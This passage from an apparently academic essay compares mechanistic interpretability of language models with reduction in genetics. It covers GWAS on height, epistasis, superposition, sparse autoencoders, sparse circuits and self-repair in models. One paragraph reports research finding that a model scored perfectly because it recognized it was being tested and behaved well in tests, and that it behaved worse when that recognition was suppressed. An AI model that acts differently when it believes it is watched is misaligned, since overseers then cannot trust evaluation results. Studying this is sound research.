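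This view is close to that of Schaffner, who in his later work gave up on sweeping reductions and settled for patchy explanations. It also resembles Waters's claim that molecular biology changed genetics mainly by giving researchers better tools. The likeness is limited because Schaffner's accounts, though patchy, were still explanations. For example, de Bono and Bargmann could say which amino acid made some worms solitary and which neurons were involved. A steering direction, by contrast, can pass its proxy task while researchers know very little about how it works.

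### The conjecture that networks are understandable

Ambitious interpretability requires that there be something in a network for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*: the algorithms that let networks generalize to new data are understandable to humans. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if it is false. Their case for looking inside networks runs roughly as follows:

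1. The world has regularities, so data about it can be compressed.
2. A network that does well on new data must have learned some of these regularities, and this gives it internal structure.
3. Its computations over what it has learned amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract.

An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This standard is stricter than predicting behavior, and researchers can use it to show that an explanation is wrong.

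The argument makes it likely that networks have structure, but not that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a zip file compresses data without making it easier to understand. Some regularities, such as those relating a protein's sequence to its shape, may have no description simple enough for a person to follow.

The conjecture has the same weakness as Schaffner's claim that a derivation of genetics was possible in principle. Each success supports it, but any failure can be explained by saying that nobody has looked hard enough. Unlike Schaffner, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make human understanding part of the claim. Rosenberg, in his later work, would probably reject that addition, because he thought that whether one thing explains another doesn't depend on whether people can grasp the explanation.

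### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to explain a network with a theory from another field. According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read. The Anthropic team asked whether anything in a language model plays the role of this workspace, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

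Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what an activation tends to make a model say. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the last layer's vector at the same or a later position $t'$. They computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in the first vector on the second, across positions and a thousand prompts. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation, followed by the model's usual output step, gives every token a score. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

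When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed representations of this kind, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They also predicted that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to state ethical principles when interrupted would improve its behavior even when it wasn't interrupted. The training did improve its behavior, and ablating the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

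The match with the brain is partial. A language model has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers once for each token, without the brain's recurrent loops. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with the team while it was in progress. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the Anthropic report evolved partly in response to their queries.

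This is similar to the interfield theories that Darden and Maull described. Sutton and Boveri also compared two lists of properties, and others then used their theory to predict what each field should find. But Sutton and Boveri claimed that genes are literally in the chromosomes, so any lasting mismatch would have refuted them. Nobody thinks that a language model is part of a brain, so the lack of recurrent loops only limits the comparison, and it is harder to say what would refute it.

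### Comparisons with biology in the literature

Explicit comparisons with genetics are rare. The fullest is Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), which asks readers to treat its analogies as speculative. Several of them involve genes:

| Neural network | Biology |
|---|---|
| The same weights used in several places | DNA that encodes repeated body segments |
| A neuron that does several unrelated things | A gene with several unrelated effects |
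| Features that compete during training | Gene variants that compete in a population |
| Neurons that excite or inhibit one another | Genes that switch one another on or off |
| The same circuit in separately trained networks | The same mutation arising more than once |

These analogies cannot all fit one mapping. Genes correspond to neurons in some rows and to features in another, while DNA corresponds to weights. Genes are made of DNA, but features are not made of weights in the same sense, because they are patterns in the activations that a network computes with its weights. Olah does not need a single mapping, since he offers the analogies as a source of ideas. But the analogies do not indicate what would count as the classical theory, and the note does not discuss reduction.

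More recent authors have chosen other precedents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use neuroscience, where researchers first asked what single neurons respond to and later asked how populations of neurons carry and transform information. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe interpretability as the biology of deep learning and want a separate theory to be its physics.

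### Complete access to the parts

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Potts concludes that AI researchers should be at least as ambitious as biologists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would dispute the word "designed", since people choose the architecture and training data but nobody writes the resulting algorithm.

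But Potts is right about access. Bridges got two different estimates of the same recombination rate, and he could not breed the same flies again to find out why. An interpretability researcher can repeat an experiment exactly, or change one number and keep everything else the same. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether a result holds for other prompts and models.

Exact interventions can still have confusing effects. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, while permanently destroying it caused only problems from which they recovered. The sudden change had disturbed other regions, so it gave a misleading picture of what the silenced region did. Networks present a similar problem. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount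 that varies with the input.

In the 1960s a reductionist could reasonably blame the lack of a derivation on missing data, but interpretability researchers have complete access to the networks they study. If they still cannot explain a network after decades of work, their failure will be stronger evidence against explanatory reduction, at least the kind people can follow, than anything critics could find in early molecular genetics.

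### No breeding population

Classical geneticists could study genes without seeing them because organisms breed. Meiosis reshuffles the parents' alleles, so a single allele appears in offspring with many different combinations of other genes. Geneticists can therefore estimate its effect by counting offspring.

Networks have no parents and no meiosis, and separately trained networks do not have corresponding loci. Neuron 500 in one has no relation to neuron 500 in another, since reordering the neurons along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Engineers can average the weights of two models that started as copies of one network, but this blends the weights, whereas Mendel's crosses worked because alleles pass through a hybrid intact.

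The best substitute is probably a set of copies of a network that researchers have trained further in different ways. The copies keep the original layout, so researchers can ask which difference in weights accounts for a difference in behavior, much as Waters asked about alleles. They can also compare prompts, checkpoints or training runs. But in each case they decide what varies and by how much, whereas geneticists can study natural variation.

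### Short-lived models

Biologists have studied the fruit fly for more than a century, so Bridges's discovery of *purple* in 1912 was still useful when others identified the mutation in DNA. Companies replace their leading language models within months, and the DeepMind team spent about that long studying one task in Chinchilla, so an explanation of a particular circuit can be out of date before anyone has checked it.

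The damage depends on what carries over to the next model. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in circuits stay fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that implement them change. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same wider region of activation space. If this holds generally, lasting knowledge of networks will mostly be about algorithms, which fits Kitcher's view better than Rosenberg's.

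Common descent gives biologists a further advantage. They had good reason to expect that the mouse version of *eyeless* would do something similar in flies, because both animals inherited the gene from a common ancestor. Models trained from scratch inherit no circuits from one another. Similarities between them are more like convergent evolution, as Olah suggests, so researchers have to check whether an old finding applies to each new model.

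### What would be reduced

The greatest difficulty for the precedent is that interpretability has no counterpart to classical genetics. By the time Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, geneticists had mapped many chromosomes and could predict the results of crosses they had never made. They had done this without knowing what genes were made of, so molecular biologists had a successful theory to explain. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a language model will do in a new situation. They have only separate findings, such as that models tend to continue repeated text or that one small model matches its opening and closing quotation marks.

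Potts thinks that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists doing without genetics. Simon and colleagues expect one, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would describe training in terms of aggregate quantities, as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each molecule. Its best-known regularities are scaling laws, which often have the form

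$$L \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is a model's prediction error, $N$ its number of parameters and $\alpha$ a constant. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the size of a model would reduce its error by about 7%. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws next to Boyle's law, and want to derive such regularities from first principles. This is close to what Nagel had in mind. But the derivation would start from the mathematics of training, not from features and circuits, and it would explain average error rather than particular behaviors. Olah's note points out that overall performance improves smoothly with size while specific abilities can jump, as basic arithmetic seemed to at about 10 billion parameters.

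Everyday psychology is a better candidate for explaining particular behaviors. It was used to explain Sonnet 4.5's perfect score: the model recognized that it was in a test and was disposed to behave well in tests. This led to the correct prediction that the model would behave worse if researchers suppressed the recognition. But everyday psychology is too imprecise to predict whether the rate of bad behavior would rise to 8% or 80%, while Bridges's map gave definite proportions for the next cross. A rise might also come from side effects of the intervention, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls a core difficulty in such experiments. And even for humans, philosophers disagree about whether neuroscience will reduce or replace everyday psychology, as Waters's examples of Churchland and Patricia Kitcher show.

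Global workspace theory falls between these two. It concerns how models reason in general, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to predict the effect of a new kind of training. But they identify the workspace by looking at activations, so the theory is already partly about the model's components. Classical genetics, by contrast, was an informative test of reduction because breeders had established it independently of molecular biology.

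Researchers could try to build such an independent theory from behavior alone. Williams and colleagues recommend systematically studying unexpected behavior in unusual cases and how a model's performance breaks down, since different algorithms fail in different ways. Hu and colleagues want researchers to specify precisely what they are explaining before they choose a level of explanation. Until researchers have a theory that covers a wide range of behaviors, they can attempt explanatory reductions one behavior at a time, but only regularities like the scaling laws are available for theory reduction in Nagel's or Schaffner's sense.

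## How many parts affect one trait or behavior

Hull, and Rosenberg in his early work, argued that the links between traits and DNA are too numerous and varied for molecular biology to explain inheritance systematically. The strength of this objection depends partly on the number of links. Geneticists can now count the DNA differences associated with a trait, and interpretability researchers can count the parts of a circuit. Neither group was testing Hull's argument, so applying their counts to it is an extrapolation.

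### DNA variants and human height

In a *genome-wide association study*, researchers look for places in the genome where differences in DNA tend to accompany differences in a trait. Most such studies use *single-nucleotide polymorphisms* (SNPs), places where some people have one nucleotide and others have another. For each SNP, researchers studying height check whether people with more copies of one allele are taller on average.

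Testing 1,385,132 SNPs at the usual 5% standard would let through about 69,000 false associations by chance. Researchers therefore count a SNP only if chance would produce an association that strong less than 5 times in 100 million, which should let through fewer than one false association.

Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data on 5.4 million people from 281 studies. About 18% of the SNPs, or roughly 250,000, passed the strict test for association with height. Most of these probably don't affect height themselves, because people tend to inherit neighboring SNPs together, and a SNP with no effect can be associated with height if it is near one that has an effect. After allowing for this, Yengo and colleagues found 12,111 independent associations. In new samples, these accounted for about 40% of the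 variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10–20% among people of other ancestries.

An association might also come from family circumstances instead of DNA. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, since they usually share a home and inherit their parents' alleles at random. The SNPs explained about a third of the variation in height between siblings, so much of the association is probably causal.

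The count depends heavily on study size. Yengo and colleagues reanalyzed earlier data and subsets of their own. In the table, "near" means within 35,000 nucleotides. All rows except the last cover only people of European ancestry.

| People in the study | Independent variants found | Share of the genome near one |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
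| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | about 21% |

A short calculation shows why. If an allele has frequency $p$ and each copy adds $\beta$ to a person's height, and heights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the SNP accounts for a share

$$q = \frac{2p(1-p)\beta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

of the variation. A study of $N$ people has about an even chance of detecting it when $Nq$ is about 30. With 130,010 people, $q$ has to be about 0.023%. For an allele with a frequency of 50%, and a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, that means 1.4 mm of height per copy. With 5.3 million people, 0.2 mm is enough. Each larger study therefore lowered the cut-off for a small effect, and the variants it added mattered less. Going from 2.5 million to 4.1 million people raised the number of variants by 40% but improved the prediction of height by less than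 2.7 percentage points.

### The omnigenic model

In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the *omnigenic model* to explain why so many variants affect a single trait. They suggested that a fairly small number of *core genes* affect the trait directly. But the genes in a cell regulate one another through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant cells can slightly affect the trait by influencing the core genes.

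According to *Chargaff’s second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, active genes can outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. At that ratio, the peripheral genes together explain more variation than the core genes if the average peripheral gene explains a little over 1% as much as the average core gene.

One rival explanation is that traits such as diabetes combine several simpler traits, each with its own genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, by proponents of the omnigenic model, answers that even a trait as simple as the blood level of urate, a waste product, can depend on a huge number of variants. A recent paper, *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence*, calls the model "now well-supported". *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports the criticism that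 the model oversimplifies complex traits.

The height data are evidence against the extreme form of the model, in which a large enough study would implicate the whole genome. The 12,111 variants lie in 7,209 regions that make up about a fifth of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these regions contain essentially all the variation in height that common SNPs can explain, whereas regions around a comparable random set of SNPs contained only about 27% of it. The height regions also contributed no more than their share to variation in body-mass index (BMI), so they are not just regions that affect every trait.

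But whether a fifth of the genome or most of it can be said to affect height depends on how wide a region is chosen. Yengo and colleagues also drew random SNPs from similar parts of the genome and found that 55% of them lay within 100,000 nucleotides of a variant associated with height in Europeans. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* states that most stretches of 100,000 nucleotides seem to contribute to height.

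The variants also cluster near 462 genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. The densest cluster, with 25 independent variants, is near *ACAN*, a gene that can cause short stature when mutated. Yengo and colleagues identified much the same broad groups of genes with 250,000 people as with 5 million, although the larger sample yielded about nineteen times as many variants. This fits the idea of a limited core, but nobody has yet established which genes most of the variants act through.

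### How much variation DNA explains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on molecular genetics draws a pessimistic conclusion from association studies. Citing a 2021 paper by Sultan, Moczek and Walsh, it reports that for obesity, type 2 diabetes, asthma and many other conditions, the DNA regions these studies have identified account for less than 10% of the variation. It adds that DNA differences cannot explain how common these conditions are.

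Height is now a clear exception to the 10% figure, but it was not at first. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first 54 regions explained about 5% of the variation. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* gives about 10% for the 180 regions known in 2010, and *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* gives 24% for some 3,290 SNPs. A low figure may therefore mean only that the studies are still too small. Yengo and colleagues estimate that mapping BMI as thoroughly as height might take about 50 million people.

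Geneticists can also estimate DNA's total contribution to a trait without identifying the variants, by checking whether people with more similar DNA are more alike in that trait. *Heritability* here means the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from the added-up effects of genetic differences. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the DNA sequences accounted for about 88% of the heritability that geneticists had estimated from family records. Variants with a frequency below 1% contributed 20 of those 88 percentage points.

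*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* estimates heritability at 74% for height and 31% for BMI. Rare variants accounted for 11% of the heritability of height, and nearly all of that came from within 35,000 nucleotides of common variants already associated with height. Including rare variants therefore increases the number of variants that affect height but adds few new regions of the genome.

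For many traits, the encyclopedia's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the variants identified so far contribute, but not of DNA's total contribution. Sultan and colleagues are still right that much of the variation has other sources, since a heritability of 31% leaves more than two thirds of the variation in BMI unexplained.

### Superposition

For neural networks, the first difficulty is deciding what to count, because many neurons are polysemantic. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions.

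Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can use three directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The first neuron is polysemantic, because all three features change its activation. To read off feature $j$ from the activation vector $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, a later layer can compute

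$$x \cdot d_j = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j) = f_j - \tfrac12 \sum_{i \neq j} f_i .$$

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A network that sets negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

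One neuron can serve several features, and one feature can involve several neurons, which looks like pleiotropy and polygeny in genetics. But if the superposition hypothesis is correct, this many-to-many relation arises partly because researchers count neurons. If they counted directions in activation space instead, they might find that each direction has a single meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find those directions. Researchers give it many more dictionary entries than the layer has neurons and train it to minimize

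$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction of $x$. The penalty $S(f)$ discourages using many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy. If only a few of the network's features are active at a time, the hope is that the cheapest solution will have one entry for each feature.

### Whether dictionary features are stable units

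Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic* (the units have no smaller parts). They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 entries.

One way to test whether a dictionary of features is complete is to insert entries from a larger dictionary into it. In one such test, some entries made the reconstruction more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated something already there. A larger dictionary thus contains both new features and different versions of old ones.

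Researchers tested whether entries are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The training objective helps explain this. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square by using "blue" and "square" together. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination and needs only one active entry per input. Because the objective penalizes active entries, it favors the nine-entry dictionary, even though the nine entries contain no more information than the six. A larger dictionary can also split one entry into several. In earlier work, one entry for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three, including one for letters and one for digits.

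Dictionary features are therefore not stable units, and the number of features that affect a behavior depends on the dictionary used. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in dictionary features.

### Attribution graphs and sparse circuits

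Despite these problems, researchers use such features to trace how a model reaches an answer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram for a single prompt whose nodes are mainly features active on that prompt and whose links estimate how much each node contributes to the next. This method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

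The other three quarters are weak evidence that the behaviors depend on too many parts, because the method has gaps. Gao and colleagues note that it does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connection strengths between features are noisy, so researchers have to work out the links separately for each prompt. The second gap is a more serious problem for explanation because it could leave researchers with the case-by-case list that Hull expected. Another method they cite needs thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links to explain a model's behavior with dictionary features.

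Gao and colleagues' sparse models avoid the need for a dictionary. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one to a set standard. Besides string closing, they studied how a model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two:

1. The model marks each opening bracket in the text so far.
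2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens, which gives an estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second head checks whether the estimate exceeds a threshold and, if so, favors two closing brackets.

The simplified diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, and it led to the prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

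The small count leaves out a lot. Gao and colleagues treated some apparently redundant parts as one and omitted from their description 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have 1,217 connections. Some nodes in these models still respond to more than one thing, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability.

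Circuits in ordinary models are about sixteen times larger than those in sparse models, so sparse training may create simple mechanisms rather than reveal them. As a first test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps between their activations. They then changed the sparse model's representation of the opening quotation mark from double to single and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. This suggests that the ordinary model had a similar representation, but not that the rest of its circuit was equally simple.

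In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights, which do not depend on a choice of dictionary. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models were individually interpretable, but this was not true of ordinary models. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Something like pleiotropy can therefore remain even at the level of single weights.

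### Units and cut-offs

Once researchers have chosen a unit, the number of parts they count still depends on their cut-off for the smallest contribution to include. Suppose that 10 parts each account for 5% of an effect and another 1,000 parts each account for 0.05%. With a cut-off of 1%, researchers would count only the first 10 parts, which explain half of the effect. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01% would raise the count to 1,010 parts, which together explain all of it.

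A more informative measure is the smallest number of parts that explains a stated share of the effect. Yengo and colleagues report that it takes around 10,000 associations to account for 80–90% of the variation in height that common SNPs explain in Europeans. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen performance target, and find that a stricter target requires more edges. In both fields, a curve showing how the count grows with the share explained would be more useful than a single number.

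The count also depends on which difference one wants to explain. Two unrelated people have different genotypes at a SNP about 31% of the time if the rarer allele has a frequency of 10%, and 62.5% of the time if both alleles are equally common. If all 12,111 SNPs fell within that range, the two people would differ at roughly 3,800 to 7,600 of them. Bridges, by contrast, bred flies so that two gene differences accounted for the traits he was counting.

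### Counts that would favor Hull or Waters

Hull argued that one classical term corresponds to many molecular mechanisms. A large number of parts does not by itself support him, because thousands of variants might all work through a few mechanisms. The evidence would support him better if researchers kept finding new kinds of mechanism as they examined more cases, and no short list covered most of them. It would be stronger still if the same parts appeared in unrelated traits or behaviors and did something different in each.

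Waters's position requires much less, predicting only that when two organisms differ in one respect, researchers can often trace most of the difference to a few parts, and that those parts will make the same difference in other organisms of that kind. His position does not depend on how many other parts both organisms need.

Within the normal range of human height, no short list of genes explains why one person is taller than another, which is close to what Rosenberg claimed about red eyes. But a mutation in a single gene such as *ACAN* can make someone unusually short, and Waters's approach works well in such cases. The stability of the broad groups of genes also counts against Hull, but only mildly, because a group such as "genes involved in skeletal growth" can include many different mechanisms.

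In neural networks, the string-closing and bracket circuits support Waters's view, but only for small, sparse models. The evidence from larger models is closer to what Hull would expect, because researchers have to trace links prompt by prompt and the features change with the dictionary. Some of this may be due to the tools. Researchers could test Hull's objection directly by tracing one behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, on more and more prompts, using a fixed set of units and a fixed cut-off, and counting the distinct circuits. If the count levels off at a small number, as it seems to for the mechanisms of dominance, researchers can explain the behavior with a short list. If it rises with every new batch of prompts, Hull's objection applies to that behavior, at least for those units.

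## Whether the effects of parts add up

A short list of parts can be a poor explanation if the parts interact. If each part contributes the same amount whatever the others do, researchers can measure the parts one at a time and add up the results. Hull's argument relied partly on cases where this fails, and Waters's difference principle avoids those cases by keeping the context fixed.

### Two genes that interact

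A simple formula measures *epistasis*, or interaction between genes. Suppose that each of two genes either works (1) or does not (0), and that $f(11)$, $f(10)$, $f(01)$ and $f(00)$ are the values of a trait for the four combinations. Then

$$e = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$$

is the effect of the first gene when the second works, minus its effect when the second does not. If the two effects simply add, $e$ is zero.

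In the early 1900s William Bateson and Reginald Punnett crossed two white-flowered strains of sweet pea and got purple-flowered hybrids. The hybrids' offspring were purple or white in a ratio of about 9:7. A sweet pea makes the purple pigment only if two genes work, and each white strain lacked a working copy of a different one. Three quarters of the hybrids' offspring inherit a working copy of a given one of these genes, so $(3/4)^2$, or 9/16, inherit working copies of both. Counting purple as 1 and white as 0 gives $e = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

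In the weed shepherd's purse, either of two genes is enough to produce triangular seed capsules. Only plants that lack both have narrow capsules. These plants make up $(1/4)^2 = 1/16$ of the offspring of hybrids, so the ratio of triangular to narrow is 15:1. Here $e = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$.

| | Plant needs both genes | Either gene suffices | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from disabling one gene in a plant with both | 1 | 0 | ½ |
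| Gain from restoring one gene in a plant with neither | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| $e$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A geneticist who disabled the sweet pea's two genes one at a time would attribute all of the color to each, for a total of 200%. The same procedure in shepherd's purse would suggest that neither gene matters. Redundancy like this is common. According to *Evaluating sequence and structural similarity metrics for predicting shared paralog functions*, about 70% of human genes have identifiable *paralogs*, genes that arose by duplication from the same ancestor. Cells can often lose either of two paralogs with little harm but die if they lose both.

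### Interaction in the mechanism and in the population

Geneticists usually study populations by asking how much of the variation in a trait the separate effects of genes can explain. The answer can be "nearly all" even when the genes interact strongly. Suppose that a share $p$ of sweet peas have a working copy of the first gene and that, independently, the same share have a working copy of the second. The separate average effects of the two genes explain part of the variance in color, and the interaction accounts for the remaining share,

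$$\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

The interaction between the two genes accounts for 5% of the variance in flower color if each gene works with probability $p = 0.9$, 14% if $p$ is 0.75, as in Bateson and Punnett's cross, and 82% if $p$ is 0.1. The pigment chemistry is the same each time, and the interaction term $e$ is always 1. When $p$ is 0.9, nearly all white plants lack only one of the two genes. The other gene almost always works, so losing one almost always turns a purple flower white.

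This helps to explain why most genetic variance can be additive even though genes work together in pathways and networks. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive effects typically account for over half of genetic variance and often for close to 100%. They used the distribution of allele frequencies to show why this happens even if genes interact. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* also distinguishes gene action from variance, and criticizes geneticists for using results about variance to dismiss interactions in gene action. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits* (2016) argues that a breakdown of variance cannot show how genes act.

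Interaction between genes can even increase the additive part of genetic variance. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus guttatus* (2015) found that it did so on average for most of the monkeyflower traits studied. Hemani, Knott and Haley go further in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* (2013), arguing that most of the genetic variance that persists under natural selection is non-additive. They think much of the variance that geneticists measure as additive is probably an artifact of this non-additive variance. Both sides could accept that a sum of separate effects may predict height well in a population without describing how the genes produce it.

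### Mutations in a protein and the choice of scale

Biologists can measure interactions more directly by making thousands of versions of one protein, with different combinations of mutations, and testing each. The results depend on the scale. Suppose that a protein's measured activity $y$ cannot go below 0 or above 1 and follows the S-shaped curve

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-s)},$$

where $s$ is a score to which each mutation adds a fixed amount. If the score starts at −4 and each of two mutations adds 3, the activity is 0.02 with neither, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both. On the scale of activity, $e$ is 0.36, but on the scale of the score it is exactly zero. The apparent interaction comes entirely from the curve.

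Park, Metzger and Thornton's *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024) reanalyzed 20 such experiments on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others, with between 32 and 160,000 possible sequences each. They fitted the curve and the effects of the amino acids together, then predicted measurements they had held back. Separate effects explained a median of 59% of the variance without the curve and 92% with it. Adding interactions between pairs of sites raised this to 96%, and three-way interactions added very little. In all but one dataset, 44 terms or fewer were enough for 90% accuracy.

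Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied in defence of some of the original experiments in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They showed that, for sites with two variants, the new method of estimating interactions gives exactly the same predictions as the regression used in most of those experiments. The methods differ only in how they describe the results, and both descriptions are correct. In their example, three combinations of two genes have the value 0 and the fourth has the value 1, as with the sweet pea. If effects are measured from the plant with neither gene, each gene does nothing alone, and the whole effect is interaction. If effects are averaged over all four combinations, each gene has an effect of its own, and these two effects together explain two thirds of the variance.

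Dupic and colleagues also object that explained variance is a poor measure of importance. An interaction among several mutations may affect few sequences but still block the path by which one protein could evolve into another, one mutation at a time. Fitting a curve can also hide real interactions. When they simulated a protein with four pairwise interactions and no curve, the results still looked curved. Some of the 20 experiments measured binding energy, which physicists would expect to add up without rescaling.

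The disagreement is sharpest over an antibody dataset in which 99.9% of 65,536 variants showed no detectable binding to their target. Adding the curve raises the share of variance explained by separate effects from 1% to 97%. Park and colleagues infer that each mutation helps a little but that most variants stay below the limit of detection. Dupic and colleagues think it more likely that several mutations do nothing alone and produce binding only together. The undetectable variants would look the same under either explanation, so they can't be used to decide between them. The case for a curve is much stronger when researchers have measured their instrument's limits separately than when they choose the curve because it makes interactions disappear.

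*The genetic architecture of protein stability* (Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues, 2024) sampled from sets of more than 10 billion possible sequences and found the rules for at least some proteins "remarkably simple". But *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships* (2020) cites abundant evidence that pairwise interactions are not enough. Adding up separate effects and applying a curve to the total seems to be a good first approximation for many proteins, but it is less reliable for the rare combinations that do something new. All of these experiments changed sites within one protein, so they don't show that the effects of different genes on an organism add up.

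### Backup components in language models

One can also apply the formula for $e$ to two components of a neural network. Let $f(11)$ be the model's score with both components intact and $f(00)$ its score with both ablated. The loss from ablating both, minus the sum of the losses from ablating each alone, equals $-e$. Redundant components therefore have a negative $e$, as in shepherd's purse.

The best-studied example is from GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, which they called *name movers*, that copy the right name to the output. They also found eight *backup name movers* that contribute more when the first three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. Ablating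 the three name movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their usual values, so that the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85 instead of 0.28. The backups' response therefore normally makes up for roughly two thirds of the loss.

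Such compensation, or *self-repair*, also occurs in other tasks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when a model recalled facts, knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. This surprised them, because models never face such damage in normal use. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) knocked out individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared how much each head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how far the score falls without it. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3, or 60%.

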